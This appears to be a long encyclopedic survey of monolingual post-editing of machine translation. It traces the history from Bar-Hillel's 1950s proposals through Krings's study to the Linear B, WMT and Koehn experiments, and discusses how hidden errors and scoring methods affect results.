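# Monolingual post-editing: correcting machine translation without access to the source language

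## What monolingual post-editing is and how it is judged

In post-editing, a person corrects text that a machine has translated. Usually the post-editor reads both languages and checks the machine's version (the raw output) against the original (the source text). This is bilingual post-editing. In monolingual post-editing, the editor has only the raw output and must work out from it what went wrong and what the text should have said. The editor must write the target language well but need not know the source language.

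The practical appeal of monolingual post-editing is that people who know a subject and write good English are much easier to find than people who can also read Arabic. *On the correctness of machine translation* (Koponen and Salmi, 2015) mentions two possible uses: having a crowd of volunteers edit messages in an emergency, and editing posts in online user forums.

Monolingual post-editing does not fit well under any of the translation industry's names for related jobs. ISO (2015) defines "revision" as checking a translation against its source, and "review" as examining the translation alone for its fitness for purpose. The reviewer must be a specialist in the subject, but review comes after revision, so someone who knows both languages has already checked the meaning. Monolingual post-editing also differs from ordinary copy-editing, because a copy-editor works on words that an author chose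 in order to say something and can usually ask the author what that was, whereas an odd phrase in raw machine output may have no intention behind it.

In its later standard on post-editing, ISO (2017) describes the work as involving three texts: the source, the machine output and the final version. An editor without the source has only the last two. A new edition is in draft, and its title, as given by the German standards institute DIN (2026), replaces "machine translation output" with "non-human translation output". Crossley explains in *ISO 18587* that the drafters wanted a term that would also cover large language models.

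Many professionals think monolingual post-editing should not exist. The American Translators Association's *Revision and its kin* gives two reasons. A well-written text can contain mistranslations that fit the context, and an editor who tidies a clumsy sentence may change its meaning without knowing it.

### Who counts as monolingual

Koponen and Salmi's definition of monolingual post-editing covers both editors who cannot consult the source text and editors who do not know its language. These are different limitations, but researchers have used the term for both.

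In practice, a company that adopted monolingual post-editing would be limited by its editors' lack of skill in the source language. Schwartz (2014) tested this situation in *Monolingual Post-Editing by a Domain Expert is Highly Effective for Translation Triage*, where an English speaker with no training in French corrected English translations of a French scientific article.

Other experimenters withheld the source text from people who could read its language. In *Monolingual post-editing*, Nitzke (2016) gave raw German output to professional and student translators who read English well, but did not show them the English source. Koponen and Salmi also withheld the source from translation students in Finland, 13 of whom were majoring in English. Krings and Koby, in *Repairing Texts*, report earlier work of this kind in which translators edited both with and without the source.

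Koehn (2010), in *Enabling Monolingual Translators*, used a third arrangement. The source sentence stayed on the screen, but it was in Arabic or Chinese, and the editors were Edinburgh students who could read neither script. They could perhaps pick out a numeral or some punctuation, or see that a word was long, but for most purposes they lacked the skill to use the source.

The difference matters because a translator who knows the source language can often work out the original from a bad translation. For example, a strange German word suggests the English word that the system misread. Some of Nitzke's translators also ran the German back through Google Translate to see what English came out. Someone with no English would get much less from doing that. Withheld-source experiments therefore probably overstate slightly how well people without the language would do. Their advantage is that the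 same person can edit both with and without the source, which isolates what the source contributes.

The term "bilingual" can be just as ambiguous. Mitchell, Roturier and O'Brien (2013), in *Community-based post-editing of machine-translated content*, compared monolingual and bilingual post-editing by volunteers from a software support forum. By "bilingual" they meant only that the volunteers could see the English source text. The volunteers rated their own English anywhere from 2 to 5 on a five-point scale, so a small difference in results between the two set-ups might be due as much to weak English as to the source text being of little help.

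### Visible and hidden errors

The rest of this discussion uses an invented example. A French medicine leaflet contains the sentence *Ne donnez pas ce sirop aux enfants qui ont de la fièvre* ("Do not give this syrup to children who have a fever"). Three systems translate it, and each makes a different mistake.

| Raw output | Error | Position of an editor without French |
|---|---|---|
| Do not gives this syrup to children who have a fever. | Wrong word form | Sees the error and can repair it |
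| Do not give this syrup to children who of it are the. | Garbled clause | Sees the error but cannot recover the meaning |
| Give this syrup to children who have a fever. | Dropped "not" | Sees nothing wrong |

The wrong word form and the garbled clause are visible errors, because a careful reader could suspect them from the English alone. The dropped "not" is a hidden error. The sentence is good English, and giving syrup to a feverish child sounds like sensible advice, so a reader could find the error only by checking the French.

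Nitzke draws a similar line between "superficial" mistakes, such as errors in spelling, grammar and word choice that can be noticed without the source, and "content" mistakes, where information is wrong, missing or added. The two divisions don't quite coincide, because the garbled clause has lost content, yet anyone can see that it has. Whether a mistake is noticeable also depends on the reader. A pharmacist who knew this syrup might question the third translation.

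The editor may repair a faulty sentence, flag it as untrustworthy so that someone who knows French can look at it, or pass it on still wrong. Triage is a workflow built on flagging, in which the monolingual editor finishes the trusted sentences and a bilingual handles the rest.

The editor will normally fix the wrong word form and miss the dropped "not". What happens to the garbled clause depends on the editor. A cautious one flags it, while a bolder one reasons that cough syrups are often unsuitable for the very young and writes "children who are under two". That guess leaves the text worse than the raw output in at least one respect, because readers could see that the original clause was garbled but have no reason to suspect the new one. Hiding a visible error in this way is the second danger that the American Translators Association describes.

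How often editors guess must depend partly on whether they have an easy way to report that they are unsure. Koponen and Salmi let their students mark a sentence "unintelligible". Schwartz's editor gave every sentence one of four labels, from "confident" to "completely unsure".

### Fluency, adequacy and comprehensibility

Judges of translation have long distinguished how well a text reads from how much of the original's meaning it conveys. A standard pair of definitions comes from the Linguistic Data Consortium's *Linguistic Data Annotation Specification* (2002), written for people judging English translations of Arabic and Chinese news. Fluency is how well formed the translation is by the rules of the target language, from 5 ("flawless English") to 1 ("incomprehensible"). Adequacy, which some researchers call fidelity, is how much of the information in the original the translation communicates,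 from 5 for all of the meaning to 1 for none.

The judge first sees the translation alone and scores its fluency. The judge then sees a trusted human translation of the same passage and scores adequacy by comparing the two. A monolingual post-editor has only the translation to work from, as the judge does when scoring fluency.

Comprehensibility is how easily a reader can understand the text, whether or not the meaning they take from it is correct. LDC treated it as part of fluency, as the lowest fluency grade shows. Mitchell and colleagues scored it separately, rating all three qualities from 0 to 4.

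The scores can part company in either direction. "Do not gives this syrup" loses a little fluency and no adequacy. The version without "not" has perfect fluency and perfect comprehensibility, and it tells parents to do what the leaflet forbids. (A hurried judge might still be generous about its adequacy, since the syrup, the children and the fever are all there. Graded scales are not well suited to errors made of one small word.)

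Mitchell and colleagues found examples of both kinds. One forum user asked "if so how do I do that", and the German output left out the word for "that". It scored 2 for fluency and 4 for both comprehensibility and fidelity, and every editor corrected it. Another user wrote "Thats what I was after", an idiom that the system translated as a fragment without a verb. The fragment scored 1 for fluency, 0 for comprehensibility and 1 for fidelity. Three of the four editors left it unchanged. The fourth changed it to the German for "That's what I thought at least", which scored 4 for both fluency and comprehensibility but 0 for fidelity.

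### What the machines get wrong

How many errors a monolingual post-editor can see depends heavily on the kind of system that made them. Rule-based systems, the oldest kind, use handwritten dictionaries and grammar rules. They tend to produce stiff but complete sentences with a word translated in the wrong sense.

Statistical systems use large collections of existing translations to learn which phrases usually correspond. The most popular design, as Koehn describes it, cuts the source sentence into chunks, considers up to about 20 translations for each, reorders them, and assembles the result using a model of what the target language normally looks like. Because the system works chunk by chunk, the pieces often don't agree with one another. Endings can be wrong, small words can be missing, and the reader may not be able to tell who did what to whom.

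Koponen and Salmi put the same English sentence, about scientists wanting to give a newly found insect a proper name in Latin, through a rule-based system and a statistical one. The rule-based system produced a mostly sound Finnish sentence but translated "proper name" as "proper noun". The statistical system translated the same part as something like "new our friend proper name".

Neural systems displaced both from about 2016. A neural network takes in the whole source sentence as numbers and generates the translation word by word, choosing each word based on the source and the words it has already written. Large language models are also neural networks, trained mainly to continue text of every kind but able to translate on request. The output usually reads well even when it is wrong. A typical bad sentence is grammatical but has a clause missing, a name swapped or the sense reversed. In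 the syrup leaflet table, errors have moved from the first two rows towards the third. Most experiments with monolingual editors date from the statistical years, so their figures need some care when applied to present systems.

### How judges score the result

The simplest way to judge post-editing is to mark each sentence correct or incorrect. Koehn's strict version of this test required fluent English with the same meaning as the source in context, and professional translators met that standard on only 61% of Arabic sentences and 66% of Chinese ones. Monolingual editors' scores on the test should therefore be compared with those figures, not with 100%.

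With a single verdict, a misplaced comma also counts the same as a reversed meaning. Koponen and Salmi judged meaning and language separately. Of the sentences the students edited, 49.8% had the right meaning, but only 29.5% were correct in both respects. The study's success rate therefore depends on whether language errors count as failures.

Graded scales can show partial success, but the results are easy to misread. Mitchell and colleagues report the share of segments whose score rose after editing. One garbled forum post had scored 0 for fluency, comprehensibility and fidelity. An editor deleted the parts that made no sense and interpreted the rest freely, raising the scores to 3, 4 and 1 respectively. The post therefore counts as improved in fidelity, though hardly any of the user's meaning survived.

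Judges compare the edited text with either the original or a reference, which is a human translation that serves as the standard. A reference lets people who don't know the source language judge adequacy. Koehn used one because no bilingual judges were available. But a reference is only one translator's solution, so a judge may mark down a good sentence for departing from it and will inherit any mistake it contains. Schwartz had no reference, since nobody else had translated the article, and asked a fluent reader of French to score each sentence against the original on a scale whose top grade was 10. Comparing with the original tests meaning better, but bilingual judges can still disagree. Koponen and Salmi, who know both languages and did their own judging, at first agreed on only 65% to 70% of sentences and had to discuss the rest. Differences of a few percentage points between studies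 therefore deserve little weight.

With any of these methods, a study that reports only the percentage correct counts both flagged sentences and unflagged errors as failures. For whoever relies on the text, the difference between the two is what matters most. In the syrup leaflet, a French speaker could resolve a flagged sentence in a minute, but an unflagged error may harm a child. Koponen and Salmi's 49.8% covers only the sentences that students edited, so it excludes the flagged ones. But they published enough detail for a recount over all 1,444 sentences, including the few that needed no repair. About 40% ended with the right meaning, and students marked 23% as unintelligible. The remaining 37%, apart from a handful that students left without any mark, had the wrong meaning and no warning for the reader.

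## Early proposals and the first experiment, 1950 to 2001

The idea that someone could finish a translation from a language they cannot read is older than the computer. In *The precursors and the pioneers*, John Hutchins, a historian of machine translation, describes a scheme that Petr Troyanskii patented in Moscow in 1933. An editor who knew only the source language would reduce each word to its dictionary form and mark its role in the sentence. A machine would replace these words with words from another language, and an editor who knew only that second language would turn them into normal sentences. Soviet scientists took no interest, and the scheme had no direct influence on later work.

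The terms "pre-editor" and "post-editor" come from Erwin Reifler, a specialist in Chinese at the University of Washington, who circulated a paper on the subject in January 1950. At the time, people expected a computer to do little more than look up each word in a dictionary, and many words have several translations. Reifler's pre-editor would mark the source text to show which meaning the author intended. Bar-Hillel (1951), in *The Present State of Research on Mechanical Translation*, illustrates this with the German word *Hahn*, which can mean a cock, the hammer of a gun or a tap. A German reader who saw that the passage was about a weapon would tag the word with a 2, and the machine would print "hammer". The post-editor would resolve any remaining problems and tidy the style.

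Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was the first person to hold a full-time post in machine translation. In his survey, he called someone who knew the target language a "post-editor" and someone who knew both languages a "bilingual editor". The monolingual editor was therefore the normal case at first. His reason was that expert translators were scarce, so a scheme that needed one for every text would not relieve the shortage.

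Leon Dostert, who had set up the interpreting system at the Nuremberg trials, told the field's first conference, at MIT in June 1952, that there were enough translators outside a few specialised fields (Reynolds, 1954, *The Conference on Mechanical Translation*). This was apparently because the amount of work adjusted to the number of translators available. Dostert thought machines would be useful mainly for specialised material that nobody was translating.

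### Choosing from columns of words

Reifler and Bar-Hillel disagreed about how much a post-editor could work out. If a German sentence has 25 words and the dictionary offers two English translations for each, there are 2 to the power of 25, or about 34 million, possible English sentences. According to Bar-Hillel, Reifler despaired of anyone picking the right one and turned to the pre-editor instead.

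Bar-Hillel thought the number was misleading, because a post-editor chooses one word at a time and one neighbouring word is usually enough to decide the choice. He drew on an experiment by Abraham Kaplan of the RAND Corporation, who gave people ambiguous words from mathematics texts and asked them to pick the right meaning. They saw each word first alone, then with a few neighbouring words, and finally in the whole sentence. Seeing two words on each side reduced the ambiguity almost to its minimum.

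Kaplan's result is weaker support than it looks, because his subjects had ordinary words on either side of the ambiguous one, whereas a post-editor would often have more lists of alternatives. Reifler (1952), in *The First Conference on Mechanical Translation*, makes this objection to the whole approach, arguing that the post-editor needs the context to choose but cannot fully understand it until some of the choices are already right. A pre-editor reads a normal text in a familiar language and understands it before making any choice.

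To show that the job was manageable, Bar-Hillel printed what a future machine might produce from a German sentence about electron microscopes. Where a German word had several translations, he listed the English options in a column, such as "modern", "new" or "fashionable"; "its", "his" or "her"; and "capacity", "efficiency", "ability to perform" or "productive power". He invited readers to pick one from each column, smooth out the result and compare it with someone else's translation of the German. The sentence means roughly that the main question in judging a modern electron microscope's optical performance is almost always how small a detail it can show faithfully.

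Most of the choices are easy, since "fashionable" clearly doesn't describe an electron microscope. "Optical capacity" and "optical efficiency" are harder to choose between because both sound like properties of a microscope, and a physicist might take "efficiency" to mean how much of the beam gets through. An editor who chose "optical efficiency" would produce a smooth sentence and have no obvious reason to check it again.

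Bar-Hillel writes that he had shown by experiment that the post-editor's task was "rather easy", but he reports neither the number of editors nor any scores. His sample also assumes a machine that has already worked out the grammar and put the words in English order, at a time when no computer had yet translated anything. However, his post-editor had more information than someone correcting a single finished version, because the columns showed where the machine had not settled on one translation and listed the alternatives.

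Bar-Hillel also disagreed with the many people who supposed that an intelligent editor could fill in the words a dictionary lacked. A dictionary of 10,000 well-chosen words would cover more than 90% of an average German text, but he thought the missing words would be the rare ones, which are the hardest to predict and carry the most information. In some places, probably the most important ones, guessing them would be impossible.

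Bar-Hillel kept a part-time role for someone who knew both languages. He imagined a bilingual chemist working with monolingual colleagues, who might get through fifty Russian papers in the time the chemist would need to translate one alone. This is close to triage. The figure of fifty was only a supposition, and Bar-Hillel doesn't explain how the colleagues would know which passages to hand over. They might not notice a badly chosen word, though they could easily spot one that was missing from the dictionary.

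### Translations that make the wrong sense

Bar-Hillel returned to this problem at the 1952 conference. His paper *The Treatment of "idioms" by a Translating Machine* discusses the German phrase *es gibt*, which is literally "it gives" but usually means "there is". The machine could print "it gives" and tell the post-editor to consider replacing it with "there is". An editor who knew no German could follow this instruction. But Hutchins (1997) points out in *Looking back to 1952* that such an editor would not know whether the replacement was right in a particular place.

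Another way would be to add "there" to the dictionary as a translation of *es* and "is" as a translation of *gibt*. This produces "there is", but *Sie gibt eine Puppe*, which means "she gives a doll", could then come out as "she is a doll".

In the discussion afterwards, Bar-Hillel said that a greater danger than gibberish was that some literal translations "will make sense but the wrong sense", and the post-editor would have no way of finding out. He was describing hidden errors before any computer had produced one. William Bull, a Spanish scholar from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), replied that such errors would be tolerable at a rate of up to about 1%.

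Whether 1% is tolerable depends on the use. An occasional false sentence matters little to someone skimming foreign articles to decide which to read, but one in something like the syrup leaflet could do real harm. Bull was also only suggesting what people might accept, and nobody at the conference could say how many such errors a machine would make.

Hutchins concludes that Bar-Hillel was mistaken to think the post-editor "need not understand the source language". He writes that good quality requires a reviser who can check the meaning against the original. But he also writes that plausible mistranslations have proved less of a danger in post-editing practice than Bar-Hillel feared. The two judgements are consistent if he is mostly describing editors who could check the original. In that case, their experience is little evidence of how dangerous such errors are when the editor cannot check.

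Reifler softened his position. In his report on the conference, he still thought the pre-editor had the easier task, but he allowed that using both editors might be best. The pre-editor would mark some of the grammar, the machine would settle as many meanings as it could, and the post-editor would handle the rest. The more choices the machine made, the clearer the post-editor's context would be, as long as those choices were correct. A wrong choice also makes the text look clearer, and it removes the list that would have shown the editor an alternative.

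### Subject knowledge in place of the language

In a passage that Reifler quotes, Victor Oswald, who taught German at UCLA, doubts that one monolingual post-editor, or even one bilingual consultant, could give much accurate help, because the job is only partly linguistic. He argues that the post-editor really needs "an intimate knowledge of the field".

Richard Richens had reached a similar view through editing a journal of plant-breeding abstracts in England. *The precursors and the pioneers* quotes his recollection that linguists who knew the grammar but not the subject produced much worse translations than scientists who knew the subject but were hazy about the grammar. This is evidence from experience, but the scientists he describes knew some of the language, so it doesn't show that a scientist who knew none would do well.

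Richens and the computer builder Andrew Booth also produced some of the earliest samples of mechanical output, using punched cards and work by hand. Their version of a French sentence about plant hormones begins "v not is not/step astonish v of establish", where *v* stands for a French word left untranslated. From the rest of the sentence, a plant scientist could probably gather that growth hormones act on certain species and not on others. Some linguists at the conference told Reifler privately that they found such samples unintelligible.

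Oswald hoped to put some of the specialist's knowledge into the machine through small glossaries for single fields, such as brain surgery. A technical term usually has one meaning within a field, so an editor would have fewer choices to make. Reifler agreed that this would help but pointed out that most of the words in a scientific text are ordinary ones, whose meaning depends more on the words around them than on the field.

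By 1954 the monolingual post-editor had become a standard part of plans for machine translation. Writing in *Mechanical Translation* that year, Victor Yngve defines a post-editor as someone skilled in the output language who "may be entirely ignorant" of the input language. He adds that knowing the input language or being an expert in the subject has been shown to improve the editor's work, but he cites no experiment. Yngve also suggests that scientists might act as their own post-editors when they only need to decide whether an article is worth a proper translation. Schools might then spend more time on post-editing and less on reading foreign science.

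Some early evidence supported this more modest use. Anthony Oettinger's Harvard thesis, *A Study for the Design of an Automatic Dictionary* (1954), proposes rough Russian-English translations for specialists to use directly. An abstract in *Mechanical Translation* reports experiments in which specialists could use such translations effectively. But being able to use a text is a lower standard than getting its meaning right. A chemist may learn enough from a rough translation to know that a paper matters and still misunderstand one of its results.

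### Krings's experiment

Four decades later, in his German postdoctoral thesis of 1994, Hans Krings examined whether monolingual post-editing would save money. An English translation, edited by Geoffrey Koby, appeared in 2001. According to its publisher's summary, Krings challenged the claim that machine translation had become effective enough for companies to cut major costs by having monolingual staff post-edit the output. He had different groups of translators post-edit texts with and without the source.

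Kittredge (2002), in *Review of Repairing Texts*, reports that the study used instructional texts, translated between German, English and French by two commercial rule-based systems, SYSTRAN and METAL. The post-editors worked in pencil on paper printouts. Koby explains that this was meant to keep conditions uniform at a time when fewer people were used to word processors.

In many of the experiments, Krings asked the post-editors to think aloud as they worked. They then listened to their comments and added further remarks. He used the results to study the economic costs, effort and mental processes involved in different kinds of post-editing.

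Asking editors to think aloud is a good way to study what they can do without the source. An edited text shows what the editor changed, but not why a wrong sentence is still there. The editor may have missed the error, or may have seen it and been unable to think of a repair. Likewise, a correct repair could be a confident inference or a lucky guess. What editors say as they work often reveals which it was. However, talking may slow them down or change how they work, so their times may not reflect how long the same job would take in an office.

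The participants were translators, whose knowledge of the source language helps them even when the source text is withheld, so the experiment is better suited to casting doubt on the cost-saving claim than to confirming it. If translators do badly without the source text, monolingual staff are unlikely to do better unless they know far more about the subject.

The claim can also be questioned without an experiment. Monolingual staff may be cheaper per hour, but the saving shrinks if they take longer over each page or if a bilingual has to check their work. To find hidden errors, the bilingual must compare every sentence with the source, which is a large part of bilingual post-editing anyway. Most of the saving therefore depends on leaving some sentences unchecked, which a company could do safely only if it knew how often its editors were wrong without realising it.

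Krings aimed to find patterns and form hypotheses for later research, not to supply a general figure of that kind. Kittredge noted his reluctance to generalise too early and called his book the most comprehensive study of post-editing to date. Jakobsen, in *Review of Repairing texts*, praised him as a creative builder of hypotheses and one of the most systematic researchers in the field. From 2012, translation scholars again compared post-editing with and without the source.

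In 1951 Bar-Hillel listed the experiments he thought the field needed, including a comparison of the speed, accuracy and cost of translation by pre-editors, post-editors and part-time bilinguals. By 2001, nobody seems to have measured how often people who could not read the source language recovered its meaning from a machine translation. Oettinger's specialists had found rough translations useful, and Krings had studied what happens when translators lose access to the source, but a company could not use either result to estimate how many of a monolingual editor's sentences would be wrong.

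## First measurements with statistical systems, 2005 to 2010

In 2005 Linear B, a company in Edinburgh, had people who knew no Arabic translate 100 Arabic news articles. It entered the results in an annual machine translation evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where all the other entries were fully automatic.

In *Linear B System Description for the 2005 NIST MT Evaluation Exercise*, Callison-Burch describes two ways the editors worked. For some articles, they corrected the output of a statistical system built at the University of Edinburgh. For others, they started with an empty box and a chart of likely English translations for each Arabic word or phrase, picked the phrases they wanted, and edited them into a sentence.

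The chart was much like the columns of words that Bar-Hillel printed in 1951, but a computer had compiled it from existing translations, and some of the options were poor. In a sentence about Turkey and Cyprus, the options for one short Arabic word were "any", "no", "of any", "i.e." and "meaning". An editor with no Arabic could choose between "any" and "no" only by deciding which made more sense.

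The editors saw each article in full. They were told to use the other sentences to guess at anything unclear and to look up untranslated names on Google.

### The "blue whiting" headline

One article had the machine-translated headline "The Group Include Blue Whiting by the Assassination of the Council Governorate", followed by "and His Brother". Blue whiting is a fish. The editor complained that the headline was impossible to decipher and changed from plain editing to the chart. The new version began "Mussab Group Claims Credit For The Assassination". In the article itself, "Abu include blue whiting" became Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq. (His surname means "from Zarqa", a Jordanian city whose name comes from the Arabic for "blue", which probably explains part of the mistake.)

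This error was obvious but hard to repair from the raw output alone. The one clue was that the article called the group the "Al-Jihad Base in the country". An editor who knew that "al-Qaeda" means "the base" might have guessed the name from this, but the chart made guessing unnecessary.

The chart may also have exposed a hidden error. In the raw output of an article about Turkey's prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, he tells a television station that "the EU can do that by imposing new conditions". In the version made with the chart, he says that the EU "cannot begin addressing us by imposing new conditions". The second version is probably right, because Erdogan rejects European pressure in the rest of the article. If so, the machine had dropped a "not", as in the syrup leaflet. Someone who builds a sentence phrase by phrase has to look at the options for every word, including small ones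 that the machine left out.

The editors also made mistakes that are hard to see. In the Erdogan article, an editor changed the raw output "in two weeks ago Summit" to "before the two week summit". The article dates from 1 December 2004 and looks ahead to decisions in the middle of that month, so the original almost certainly said that the summit was two weeks away. In the al-Zarqawi article, the raw output gives the date as 1 January and the edited version as 19 January. The article says that the group made its announcement on a Saturday, which matches 1 January 2005 but not 19 January, a Wednesday.

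### How good were the Linear B translations?

According to Callison-Burch, editors found the chart slow but felt more confident in the translations they made with it. He did not report whether their confidence was justified. His paper ends with questions for later analysis, including whether the chart led to better translations than plain editing, how much either method improved the machine translation, and how long editors took compared with a bilingual translator. Koehn wrote five years later that the quality of the translations was "not properly evaluated".

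NIST did score the entry with BLEU, an automatic measure that counts how many of a translation's words and short phrases also appear in human reference translations. Linear B scored 0.43 out of 1, compared with 0.40 for the Edinburgh system that its editors had started from and 0.51 for Google, which came first (NIST, 2005). NIST listed the entry separately because the automatic systems could learn only from material dated before 1 December 2004, while the editors knew about later events and could search the web, which helps when guessing at names in the news.

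*Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, by Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, reports that Linear B's entry ranked first of seven in the human evaluation but sixth by BLEU. The judges were English speakers who rated fluency and adequacy on LDC's scales. In one sentence, the Iranian foreign minister, Kharazi, was boycotting a conference. The automatic system that ranked second by BLEU omitted the boycott and produced "Kharazi's statements to the conference because of the Jordanian King". Two judges gave it 3 and 2 for both fluency and adequacy. Linear B's version said that he "will not attend the conference", and the judges gave it 5 and 4 for both.

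The ranking is good evidence that people who knew no Arabic could improve on the machine translation of 2005. But it does not show how many sentences they got right, and it combines the two editing methods.

### Editing as a test of the machine

The Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation was another annual contest, in which research groups translated the same news articles between English and several other European languages. In 2009 its organisers, who included Callison-Burch and Koehn, began to test the systems by having people edit the translations without seeing the source. *What is a Better Translation?* (Koehn, 2011) explains that asking readers questions about a translation can test whether it is understandable, but good questions are hard to write. The organisers therefore asked only what each sentence meant, and readers answered by rewriting it in good English, or whichever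 language the system had translated into.

In the evaluation reported in *Findings of the 2009 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues, 2009), an editor saw one machine-translated sentence, without the source, a reference or the surrounding text, and had to make it as fluent as possible. The editor could also choose "No corrections needed" or "Unable to correct". Later, judges who could see the source and a reference decided whether each result was fully fluent and had the same meaning as the reference. The organisers collected 8,655 edits and 31,524 of these yes-or-no judgements.

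Their examples include several edited translations of a French sentence about falling demand for *matières premières*, or raw materials. One editor correctly wrote that "demand for raw materials, including oil, should slow down". Another wrote that "the first matters affected, oil included, should slow down themselves". *Matières premières* literally means "first matters", so the second editor had apparently received a word-for-word translation and tried to build a sentence around it.

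In 2010 the organisers showed editors five consecutive sentences at a time, because they thought the lack of context had made the task too hard. *WMT 10 Shared Tasks* (Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues, 2010) lists the best result for each language pair. Most are well above those of 2009, but some come from very few sentences. *Findings of the 2010 Joint Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues, 2010) gives the counts for every system, and adding them up produces a more reliable figure.

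| Into English from | Best system accepted, 2009 | Best system accepted, 2010 | All systems together, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 41% | 71% (39 of 55) | 49% (398 of 805) |
| French | 52% | 58% (23 of 40) | 43% (381 of 886) |
| German | 47% | 80% (8 of 10) | 41% (320 of 779) |
| Czech | 25% | 60% (3 of 5) | 27% (124 of 455) |

The best Czech system's 60% is three sentences out of five, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The totals in the last column are much more reliable, and they suggest that editors without the source produced an acceptable sentence a little under half the time for Spanish, French and German, and about a quarter of the time for Czech. The results don't show how much the extra context helped in 2010, because the articles and many of the systems had also changed.

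Most of these editors probably knew the source language, unlike the monolingual editors a company would use. They were mainly researchers who had entered the contest, along with volunteers and a few paid workers, and the organisers did not check which languages they knew. Someone who edited English translated from French may well have been able to read French. The results are therefore best compared with those of experiments such as Nitzke's, which withheld the source text.

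The organisers also put human translations through the same process. In 2009 judges accepted between 69% and 98% of them, depending on the languages, so even a perfect machine translation system would not have scored 100%. Koehn suggests that some of the human translations contained real mistakes and that people often reject other people's translations. Editors may also have made good sentences worse.

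The test worked poorly as a way of ranking systems. The official ranking was always based on people's comparisons of several systems' translations of the same sentence. In 2009, Callison-Burch and colleagues measured how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order). Agreement was 0.94 for English to Czech, 0.06 for Spanish to English and −0.6 for English to Spanish. Some systems had as few as 23 edited sentences, and some people are better editors than others. The organisers called the method experimental and warned against using it to compare systems.

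The judging was fairly consistent. Two judges gave the same verdict on 77% of the edited sentences they both saw, and a judge who saw a sentence twice gave the same verdict both times in 87% of cases.

### Koehn's experiment

Koehn used the same kind of test to study the editors instead of the machines. His ten Edinburgh students each worked on eight short news stories, four translated from Arabic and four from Chinese, with 67 sentences in total. They had the source text on the screen but could not read it. The statistical systems that translated the stories were close to the best of the time.

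Each editor worked on half the stories by plain editing. For the other half, the editor had a chart of phrase options like Linear B's, and the program suggested how to continue the sentence as the editor typed. Koehn (2012), in *Computer Aided Translation*, adds that editors could see the full story and change earlier sentences.

NIST had used the stories in its 2008 evaluation, so four professional translations of each already existed. One served as the reference, and the judges assessed the other three alongside the students' work, which gave a professional score for comparison. For every sentence, the judges saw the reference with two sentences of context on either side and applied Koehn's strict test.

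On average, the monolingual editors got 35% of the Arabic sentences and 28% of the Chinese sentences right, compared with 61% and 66% for the professionals. The monolingual editors worked at about 500 words an hour, which Koehn compares to the lower end of professional speed, so they didn't save any time.

Individual editors' scores varied widely, from 23% to 50% for Arabic and from 12% to 50% for Chinese. One student scored 50% in both languages. Two others did about as well in Arabic, with 50% and 48%, but scored only 26% and 31% in Chinese.

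The stories differed even more.

| Story | Professionals | Plain editing | Phrase options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese: inspectors for North Korea's reactors | 76% | 32% | 40% |
| Chinese: deadly rain in India | 70% | 39% | 33% |
| Chinese: genes and irregular heartbeat | 61% | 19% | 17% |
| Chinese: an American goalkeeper's retirement | 64% | 12% | 36% |
| Arabic: arrests and a suspicious car in Britain | 60% | 10% | 13% |
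| Arabic: a UN report on the Sahara | 57% | 34% | 43% |
| Arabic: calls for Pakistan's president to resign | 72% | 45% | 36% |
| Arabic: Iraqi forces taking over security | 50% | 45% | 39% |

Poor raw output explains only part of this. The story about the suspicious car had a higher BLEU score than any of the Chinese stories, yet it produced the worst result for plain editing. The story about rain in India had the lowest BLEU score of all eight, and editors got 39% of it right. BLEU gives every word the same weight, so a machine translation can score well while missing the few words an editor most needs.

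### Phrase options and sentence length

Phrase options made almost no difference for Arabic, where editors scored 34% with them and 35% without. For Chinese, editors scored 30% with the options and 26% without. Koehn concludes that the options improved the Chinese translations, but each score has a margin of error of four points, so the difference could be due to chance.

The advantage also comes almost entirely from the goalkeeper story, where the score rose from 12% to 36%. Without that story, and with the other three weighted by number of sentences, editors scored about 31% by plain editing and 30% with the options. As with the blue whiting, the chart seems to help when the raw output is hopeless but does little otherwise.

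Koehn expected long sentences to be harder and was surprised to find no consistent effect. But the results look quite consistent if one considers plain editing separately.

| Sentence length | Arabic, plain editing | Arabic, options | Chinese, plain editing | Chinese, options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 words | 56% | 48% | 48% | 21% |
| 16 to 30 words | 41% | 37% | 25% | 32% |
| More than 30 words | 27% | 29% | 17% | 33% |

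With plain editing, the success rate falls by half or more between the shortest and longest sentences in both languages. This is probably because the statistical system had more pieces to put in order in a long sentence, and an editor who could not read the source had more ways of putting them back together. Long sentences also have more places to make a mistake, but that does not fully explain the drop, because it would have affected the professionals too, and their scores show no steady decline.

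The exception is Chinese with phrase options, where short sentences had the worst results. Koehn offers no explanation. The machine may have already translated many of the short sentences fairly well, and editors who started again from the chart lost that version. But there were only a few short sentences, so one or two odd ones could have had a large effect.

### What went wrong

Koehn singles out names as a severe problem. One Chinese story quoted Gordon Johndroe, a White House spokesman. Chinese writers spell foreign names with characters that sound roughly similar, and the machine translated one of these characters by its meaning, producing "Strong zhuo". Some editors left this unchanged. Another changed it to "Qiang Zhuo", *qiang* being the Chinese for "strong". This is worse for a reader who has only the English, because it looks like the name of a Chinese official, while "Strong zhuo"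 is obviously a mistake.

Numbers also caused trouble. In the reference translation of the story about rain, 243 mm fell on Mumbai in two days. One of the professionals wrote 243 cm, and some of the students also had problems with the figure. A careful reader should be suspicious of nearly two and a half metres of rain in two days, but a smaller mistake, such as 234 mm, would be a hidden error. Koehn thought better software could fix the translation of numbers fairly easily.

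In other sentences, the editors had most of the right words but could not tell how they fitted together. In the reference translation of one sentence from the goalkeeper story, the next match, against Colombia, would probably be the last appearance in the tournament for both the American team and its goalkeeper, Keller. The raw output mentions the Colombian team and then has "it is very likely that the united states and kai", followed by "in the americas cup final performance". One student took this to mean that Colombia and the United States would both reach the final. The student who scored 50% in both languages worked out the right meaning, including that "kai" was Keller. Both versions make sense, and a reader would need to know something about the tournament to choose between them.

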